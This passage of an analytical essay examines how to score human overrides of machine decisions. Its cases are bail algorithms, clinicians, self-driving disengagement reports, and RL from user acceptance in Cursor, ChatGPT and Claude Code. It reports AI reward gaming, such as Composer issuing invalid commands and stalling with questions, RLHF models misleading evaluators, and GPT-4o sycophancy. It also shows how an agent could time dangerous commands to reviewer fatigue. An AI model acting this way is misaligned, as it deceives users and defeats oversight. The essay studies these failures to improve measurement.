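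The payoffs used earlier were 1 for a correct decision that goes through, −5 for a wrong one and −4 for a wrongful rejection. With these payoffs, the accepted proposals earn 855 − 225 = 630 points. Penalties for wrongful rejection remove between 0 and 400 points, so the machine's score is between 230 and 630. That range is too wide for a designer to tell whether a new version of the machine is better than the old one.

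The success rate of the accepted proposals, 95%, is a good estimate for the rejected ones only if reviewers reject at random. In that case, 95 of the rejections would be wrongful. If reviewers can spot errors at all, the rejected proposals will be worse than the accepted ones, and the true number will be below 95. But 95 may not be a safe upper limit, because the true number would be higher if reviewers did worse than chance, as some bail judges appear to do.

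### Carrying out some rejected proposals anyway

The most direct remedy is to pick ten of the 100 rejected proposals at random and carry them out. If six prove correct, an estimated 60% of the rejections were wrongful. With only ten results, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the penalty could be anywhere from 104 to 352 points. Forty trials with the same success rate would narrow the interval to about 43% to 75%.

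The ten refusals have to be chosen at random. If reviewers picked them, they would probably pick the ones they were least sure about, and the estimate would be too high for the rest.

Such a trial also does harm. With the payoffs above, the six correct proposals gain 6 points and the four wrong ones lose 20. The trial may be tolerable if mistakes are small and reversible, such as filing a photo in the wrong album. It is unacceptable if a wrong decision could do serious or permanent harm, such as giving an insulin dose that a nurse has refused, or if the people affected haven't agreed to take part.

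The trial also takes away the reviewer's veto in the chosen cases. Reviewers should know this in advance, and they need a way to exclude a case when they have specific evidence of danger. Each exclusion reduces the range of refusals the trial can measure. If reviewers exclude every refusal they made for safety reasons, the estimate covers only refusals made for other reasons, which matter least.

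### Estimates that leave the rejections in place

Reviewers differ in how much they reject, and a researcher can use those differences in place of an experiment. Suppose a rota assigns the proposals, so that each reviewer gets a similar mix. A strict reviewer accepts 80% of proposals, and 98.5% of those prove correct. A more lenient one accepts 90%, and 95% of those prove correct. If the trend is linear, a reviewer who accepted everything would be right 91.5% of the time, or on 915 proposals out of 1,000. Out of the same number, the lenient reviewer accepted 855 correct proposals, so the other 60 must be among the 100 rejected.

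This method requires that cases be assigned to reviewers as if at random, that the trend continue beyond the most lenient reviewer, and that reviewers affect the results only by accepting or rejecting decisions. The estimate is very sensitive to small errors in the trend. If the line ended at 90.5% instead of 91.5%, the estimate would fall from 60 wrongful rejections to 50.

A separate panel can instead review the rejected proposals afterwards. This assumes that the panel can recognise a correct decision without seeing its result. The designer can partly test this by mixing in accepted proposals whose results are known. Suppose that, in this test, the panel approves 95% of the correct proposals and 40% of the wrong ones. If it also approves 73 of 100 rejected proposals, about 60 of the 100 were correct, because 0.95 × 60 + 0.40 × 40 = 73. This correction fails if the rejected proposals are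 harder to judge than the accepted ones, as they often will be.

Simulation can predict what would have happened if the rejected decision had been carried out. For a program that edits files, this can be nearly as good as observing the actual result, since the designer can run the rejected command on a copy. For a car, the simulation must also predict what other people would have done, such as a cyclist in the next lane.

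If none of these assumptions is believable, the designer can report only the bounds, 0 to 100. They are honest but seldom useful.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the city's judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention, and the judge can overrule it.

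The 62 judges overruled 18% of the recommendations. Whether anyone can see the result depends on the direction of the override:

| | Judge releases (result known) | Judge detains (result unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm recommends release (84% of cases)** | 88% | 12% (override) |
| **Algorithm recommends detention (16% of cases)** | 54% (override) | 46% |

The top right cell of the table counts roughly 3,800 people who stayed in jail although the algorithm recommended releasing them. Nobody knows how many of them would have complied with the conditions of release if they had been released.

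Even overrides with known results are hard to score individually. The published rates imply that about 29% of the defendants whom judges released against the recommendation committed misconduct, about twice the rate for those released in line with it. The other 71% did not, so each of those overrides looks correct when judged by its result. But a recommendation to detain means that the defendant is in the riskiest sixth of cases, not that misconduct is more likely than not. A judge could be right about most individuals in that group and still choose worse than the algorithm overall.

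Angelova and colleagues therefore score judges instead of single overrides. For each judge *j* they calculate

Δ*M* = *M*(*j*) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate)

where *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge may overrule the algorithm simply to release more people. If she follows the algorithm's ranking and only moves the cut-off, Δ*M* is 0. If she ranks defendants differently, Δ*M* shows whether her ranking is better or worse.

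The algorithm's half of the comparison includes people whom the judges detained, so some of the outcomes are unknown. The researchers estimated them by comparing lenient and strict judges. A shift rota assigned judges to cases, and the judges' release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. Extending the trend to a release rate of 100% gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated this for defendants below various risk scores to estimate how the algorithm would have done at each release rate.

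By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average they raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The 90% estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 6 points, but the standard error for the 69% estimate is about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 41%.

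The lottery finding suggests that judges were, on average, detaining the safer defendants. Misconduct among the defendants they released was 15.9%, which is higher than the estimate for all defendants. If both figures are right, the rate among those in jail would have been only about 9%. That 9% is very uncertain, because a 1-point error in the estimate for all defendants changes it by about 6 points. Releasing everyone would lower the rate per released defendant, but it would raise the total from about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants to nearly 15.

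Without the trend line or any other assumption about the missing results, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers also tried a compromise that extends the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and uses bounds for the remaining defendants. The share was then at least 87%, so the conclusion doesn't rest on a long extrapolation. The results were similar when they counted only new arrests or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Against a more sophisticated algorithm, of a kind Kleinberg and colleagues developed in 2018, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

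### Overrides that add information and overrides that add noise

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second. To find what distinguished the better judges, Angelova and colleagues split judges into two groups. Their threshold was generous, counting a judge as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

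Both groups overruled the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A penalty based on the number of overrides would therefore have been about the same for both groups.

To find where the high-skill and low-skill judges differed, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the information the algorithm had. The two models performed about equally well, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they used something helpful that the algorithm lacked. The low-skill judges did worse than their model because they were also responding to something outside the algorithm's data, but it made their decisions worse.

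Some of that extra information is visible in the court's risk reports. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts risk well, and more likely to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict it well. After an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and low-skill judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

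The better judges' results may have another explanation. These judges were 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision before trial. If those conditions prevent misconduct, the judges were improving the outcomes of the people they released as well as choosing whom to release. That would still be a good reason to keep them in charge, but it would violate the assumption that judges affect results only by releasing or detaining people.

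### A court trial with a different result

A randomised trial avoids many of these assumptions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) randomly varied whether a judge received an algorithm's recommendation. The judge made the final decision in every case, so no one had to carry out a decision that a judge had rejected.

The recommendations didn't make judges more accurate in deciding when to impose cash bail. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would have made the decisions less accurate. These results are nearly the opposite of what Angelova and colleagues found.

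The two findings can both be true, because the courts, the algorithms and the measures of accuracy differ. A score that counts errors in both directions depends on how often an algorithm recommends cash bail, while Δ*M* holds the release rate fixed. An algorithm that ranks defendants well but has a badly placed cut-off could therefore do well on Δ*M* and poorly on accuracy. The comparison with an algorithm acting alone is also less direct than the comparison between judges with and without advice, since no algorithm decided any of the cases in the trial. A designer shouldn't assume that the 90% from one city is the share of bad overriders anywhere else.

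### Clinicians who depart from advice

Medical evidence is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of doctors who treated atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Doctors often depart from the treatment guidelines for these patients, which could be wise if a patient would respond to treatment differently from most. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences of this kind did not justify most departures, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random.

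A doctor might have had a good reason for an override that wasn't measurable, such as noticing that the patient was frail or kept forgetting his pills. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), whom Angelova and colleagues cite, found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do. That may be because they know something the guidelines leave out. Doctors are unlikely to be careless with their own families, though they could be overconfident.

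A guideline also differs from a machine that proposes a treatment for one patient. The insulin trial by Dubois and colleagues is closer to that case, but they don't explain how anyone decided which overrides were justified. A panel that compared each dose only with the software's data would count an override as an error if the nurse based it on information missing from that data.

### Who should label an override

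If the machine is penalized for wrongful rejections, the person who overrode it has an obvious reason to call the rejection rightful, and so does the machine, which loses *c* for each wrongful rejection and nothing for a rightful one. If those two decide the labels between them, wrongful rejections will disappear from the record. If the reviewer is penalized instead, a machine rewarded for acceptance has an incentive to call rejections wrongful, and the two will disagree about almost every label.

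Even honest ratings from the machine and the person wouldn't be enough to judge an override. A machine that rates its own rejected proposal uses the same estimate that produced the proposal, so its rating adds no new evidence. The person has the same problem, and may also have been responding to something other than the merits of the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the judges' decisions had not improved even though they overrode fewer recommendations.

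A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an explicit recommendation. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that advice changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed the advice is easier to defend if the defendant reoffends.

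The labels should therefore come from people who know the field, have no stake in either side, and use actual results wherever these exist. They should see the information the machine and the reviewer each had at the time, but not who proposed what or how the case ended, since a bad outcome makes almost any decision look foolish. This requires the reviewer to record a reason for each override. In the case Amrein and colleagues describe, the nurse's reading of 4.5 never reached the system, so a panel working from the system's log would have missed the most important fact.

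The panel should also give two labels, one for the machine's decision and one for the override, because a sensible override can still turn out to be wrongful. For the override, Douer and Meyer offer a formula:

reasonableness = e^*U*(chosen action) / e^*U*(best action)

Here *U* is the expected value of an action given what the person knew. The best action scores 1, and an override worth one point less than accepting scores e^(−1), or about 0.37. The score depends heavily on the units. If the designer multiplies every payoff by ten, the same override scores about 0.00005, so the panel has to fix the scale before comparing scores. Only the label on the machine's decision should count toward the machine's score. The other label is useful for training reviewers.

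### Counting the times a driver takes over

For years, California used overrides as a public measure of self-driving cars by requiring companies that tested them to report *disengagements*. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as cases where the self-driving mode was switched off because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. The obvious score is miles per disengagement. Like the training rule that deducts a point for every intervention, it counts rightful and wrongful rejections the same.

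Suppose two drivers each test the same car over the same 10,000 miles. The car gets into 20 worrying situations, four of which would end in a crash if the driver didn't take over. A cautious driver takes over all 20 times, so the car averages 500 miles per disengagement. A relaxed driver takes over five times, including in three of the four dangerous situations, so the car crashes once but averages 2,000 miles per disengagement, four times the cautious driver's figure.

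A company that wants a good figure can tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, or it can test on empty roads. The phrase "safety required" doesn't prevent this, because someone at the company has to decide what safety required, and there is no record of what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) eventually gave up on the measure. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the measure covered precautionary and routine interventions and gave no meaningful insight into safety. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, which is broader than the written definition, so companies may well have disagreed about what to count. The reports also left out much of the driving that mattered most to the public. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle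 Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, but companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits.

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that tests with a driver to report each month every time the driver took over in response to a *system failure*, meaning a malfunction that stops the car from driving reliably. Each report gives the time, the place and a plain description of the cause. The company must include the event regardless of what its simulations predict would have happened without the takeover. This closes a loophole, because the company could otherwise use its own software's prediction to justify leaving the event out. Monthly mileage reports provide the distances needed to turn the counts into rates. These duties begin 120 days after the regulations take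 effect.

The change should help with cautious drivers, whose precautionary takeovers no longer count against the car. But it may drop some rightful rejections. A car can misjudge a gap in traffic even when its sensors and software work normally, and a company could argue that this was a bad decision, not a malfunction. The count also still depends on the driver, because it leaves out failures that nobody responds to.

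Other measures rely less on the driver's judgement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists hard braking among the new safety metrics, and police can now issue a notice to the company when its car commits a moving violation. Companies testing without a driver must report when a car gets stuck, how long it stood there, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. Without that report, a driverless car could keep a clean record by stopping in the road whenever it was uncertain and staying there until a person moved it.

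## Deployed AI systems trained on users' acceptance and rejection

Car makers and hospitals collect overrides slowly, but users of a popular code editor can accept or reject millions of suggestions, so its maker can use their decisions directly as a reward.

### Points for every accepted suggestion

Cursor is a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next change and makes it if the programmer presses the Tab key. Its model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains the model on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *q* is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion is worth

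0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25

The model should therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. A designer can set a different threshold *t* by giving a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The company releases a version of the model, collects users' reactions to its suggestions, and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded suggestions more likely. It then repeats the process with the new version. The method requires reactions to the current version because the model may no longer make the suggestions that users saw earlier. Releasing a version and collecting reactions to it takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

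Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and still accept about 30. The number they reject would fall from 70 to 49. Fewer unwanted suggestions would help users concentrate, but this doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

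### Correctness is missing from the reward

In the notation of the four-payoff score, the simplified reward sets *a* to 0.75, *b* to −0.75, *c* to 0.25 and *d* to −0.25. The values of *a* and *c* look ordinary, but those of *b* and *d* are negative. The model earns 0.75 for a wrong suggestion that the user accepts, the same as for a correct one, and loses 0.25 for a correct suggestion that the user refuses.

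These payoffs train a system to make suggestions that programmers will accept, even if they are less likely to be right. A suggestion that is right 90% of the time but looks odd, so that programmers accept it only 20% of the time, earns an average reward of −0.05, and training will suppress it. One that is right half the time but looks familiar, so that they accept it 60% of the time, earns 0.35.

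Rejections are also hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, modelled on Cursor's, that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes some other edit. This rule records a rejection even if the programmer was answering the phone, or agreed with the suggestion and typed the same line by hand.

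Acceptance is still a reasonable reward for short completions. The programmer usually knows what they were about to type, can read a line or two at a glance, and can delete a mistake. Acceptance becomes a worse reward as the output gets longer, because people accept more that they haven't checked.

### An agent that asked questions to avoid editing

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) described a training cycle of about five hours, with a reward drawn from users' responses. In a comparison between versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit stays is better evidence of its quality than whether the user pressed a key to accept it, since the user has had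 time to find mistakes, although edits with unnoticed bugs also stay.

Training also exposed two gaps in the reward. One arose because Cursor had been discarding cases where Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A discarded case couldn't lose points, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

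Because of the other gap, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Some of the questions were presumably useful, but the reward never made asking another one worse than making an edit. Jackson and colleagues write that editing would have declined steeply if they hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

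Benavoli and colleagues warned designers against penalising questions, but Composer had the opposite problem, because it lost no points for asking a question instead of editing. A small deduction for each question, proportional to the attention it takes, would address this, although Jackson and colleagues don't describe their correction in that much detail.

They argue that this kind of exploit is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated benchmark, because people who are trying to get work done will complain. That is plausible for an agent that won't edit, but much less so for one that makes wrong edits look right, because its users are satisfied.

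### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval can lead models to mislead people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a language model on a reward that imitates people's judgements. The researchers used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

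For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and a specific one based on people's judgements of arguments about passages like those in the task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to learn from, so they based the reward on how people check programs. Their evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward was 1 if a program passed its two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise.

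The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count wrongful acceptances:

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
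| **Change in approval** | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| **Evaluators' error rate, before and after** | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| **Wrong outputs accepted, before and after** | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the remaining errors were not harder to spot just because the questions were harder.

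In the programming task, the evaluators' rate of catching errors fell from 70% to 52%, close to the drop from 80% to 50% that persuasion caused in the hypothetical four-payoff example. The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In the reading task, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

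The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the decline. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often. This is the best evidence that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

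The experiment is limited by its models, which are weak by current standards, and by its evaluators, who worked under time pressure on material they hadn't chosen. A programmer who will have to maintain the code has more reason to check it closely. Still, nobody instructed these models to mislead anyone, and a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs did little better than chance on these models.

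### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*: its answers were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of good advice. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

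OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down trains the model in the same way as a rejected suggestion, although it is not an override because the user has already read the answer. OpenAI believes the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

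That is OpenAI's early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company didn't publish a comparison with the ratings removed, so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed. The evidence about testing is stronger. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to settle the matter. It relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

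The trial with users could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage, and a sycophantic model does well on all of them. A designer who trains a system on approval needs at least one test that approval can't influence, such as questions where the user is known to be mistaken. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release on expert judgement even if users like it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice people come to regret, but not with errors they never discover.

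### How often people overrule a coding agent

Companies can also learn from approvals without training on them. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on approvals, all for its own agent, Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. In August, Anthropic reported 97%, which means the rejection rate had fallen from 7% to 3%.

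The requests may have changed as well as the users. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so the 97% figure covers only the requests that were still made.

Interruptions, by contrast, are more common among experienced users. Anthropic thinks this reflects a change of strategy, since users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, and experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. It also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings pushed beginners towards approving each action. People who dislike the agent probably also stop using it long before their 750th session, so the two groups likely differ in more than experience.

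Many interruptions have little to do with a wrong decision. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 19%, the user already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. A reward that deducts a point for every interruption would penalise the agent in all of these cases.

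Fewer human interventions sometimes go with better work. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, so an independent check would make the finding more convincing.

### Three reasons for a falling rejection rate

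A rejection rate can fall because the machine's decisions improve, because people trust it more, or because they pay less attention. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 proposals and reviewers reject 100. Later, they reject 60 of another 1,000. The hypothetical figures below show how each cause could produce the same fall:

| | Wrong proposals | Wrongful rejections | Rightful rejections | Wrongful acceptances |
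|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Better decisions** | 10 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| **More trust** | 100 | 24 | 36 | 64 |
| **Less attention** | 100 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Better decisions cut wrongful acceptances from 50 to 5. In the trust row, reviewers are as good as before at telling correct proposals from incorrect ones but need stronger evidence of an error before they reject. In the attention row, they approve 40% of proposals without reading them. Wrongful acceptances rise in both of these rows. The approval log shows 60 rejections in all three cases, so a machine trained on acceptance would earn the same reward in each.

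Planted errors can show whether the reviewers have changed. In the example, reviewers catch half of the wrong proposals at first, and they still catch half if only the machine has improved. They catch 36% if they have come to trust the machine more, and 30% if they have become less attentive. Anthropic ran a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

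This suggests that attention fades, but the testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing. People who approve quickly may also get through 50 requests sooner, so part of the difference could come from who was still being tested by then. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the 89% means little without knowing how often the check blocks safe commands.

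Trust and inattention are harder to tell apart. Distinguishing a catch rate of 36% from one of 30% takes roughly 1,000 planted errors in each group, whereas records of how people review are easier to collect. A trusting reviewer still opens the details of a request to delete files and spends longer on it than on a request to rename a file, while an inattentive reviewer approves one just as quickly as the other. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they still read some of what the agent shows them, even if they approve most commands with little scrutiny.

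A designer can also mix some old proposals in with the new ones that reviewers see. If reviewers now accept proposals they would have refused six months ago, the reviewers have changed. An independent panel can check whether the machine has changed by judging a random sample of proposals from each period without knowing which period each came from. Following the same users over time avoids confusing the effect of experience with differences between users who keep using the product and those who stop.

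Finally, the designer can measure harm that occurs after approval, which an approval rate leaves out. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

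The cause matters most if approvals are used in training. Neither company reports applying Cursor's simplified rewards to the approvals in Anthropic's experiment. If a designer did, a dangerous command would earn 0.58 on average early in a session, when 83% of testers let it through, and 0.70 after 50 requests, when 95% did. The agent would earn more by holding such commands until reviewers were tired. If the automated check replaced the human reviewers, a dangerous command would lose 0.14 on average, but each one that got past the check would still earn 0.75.
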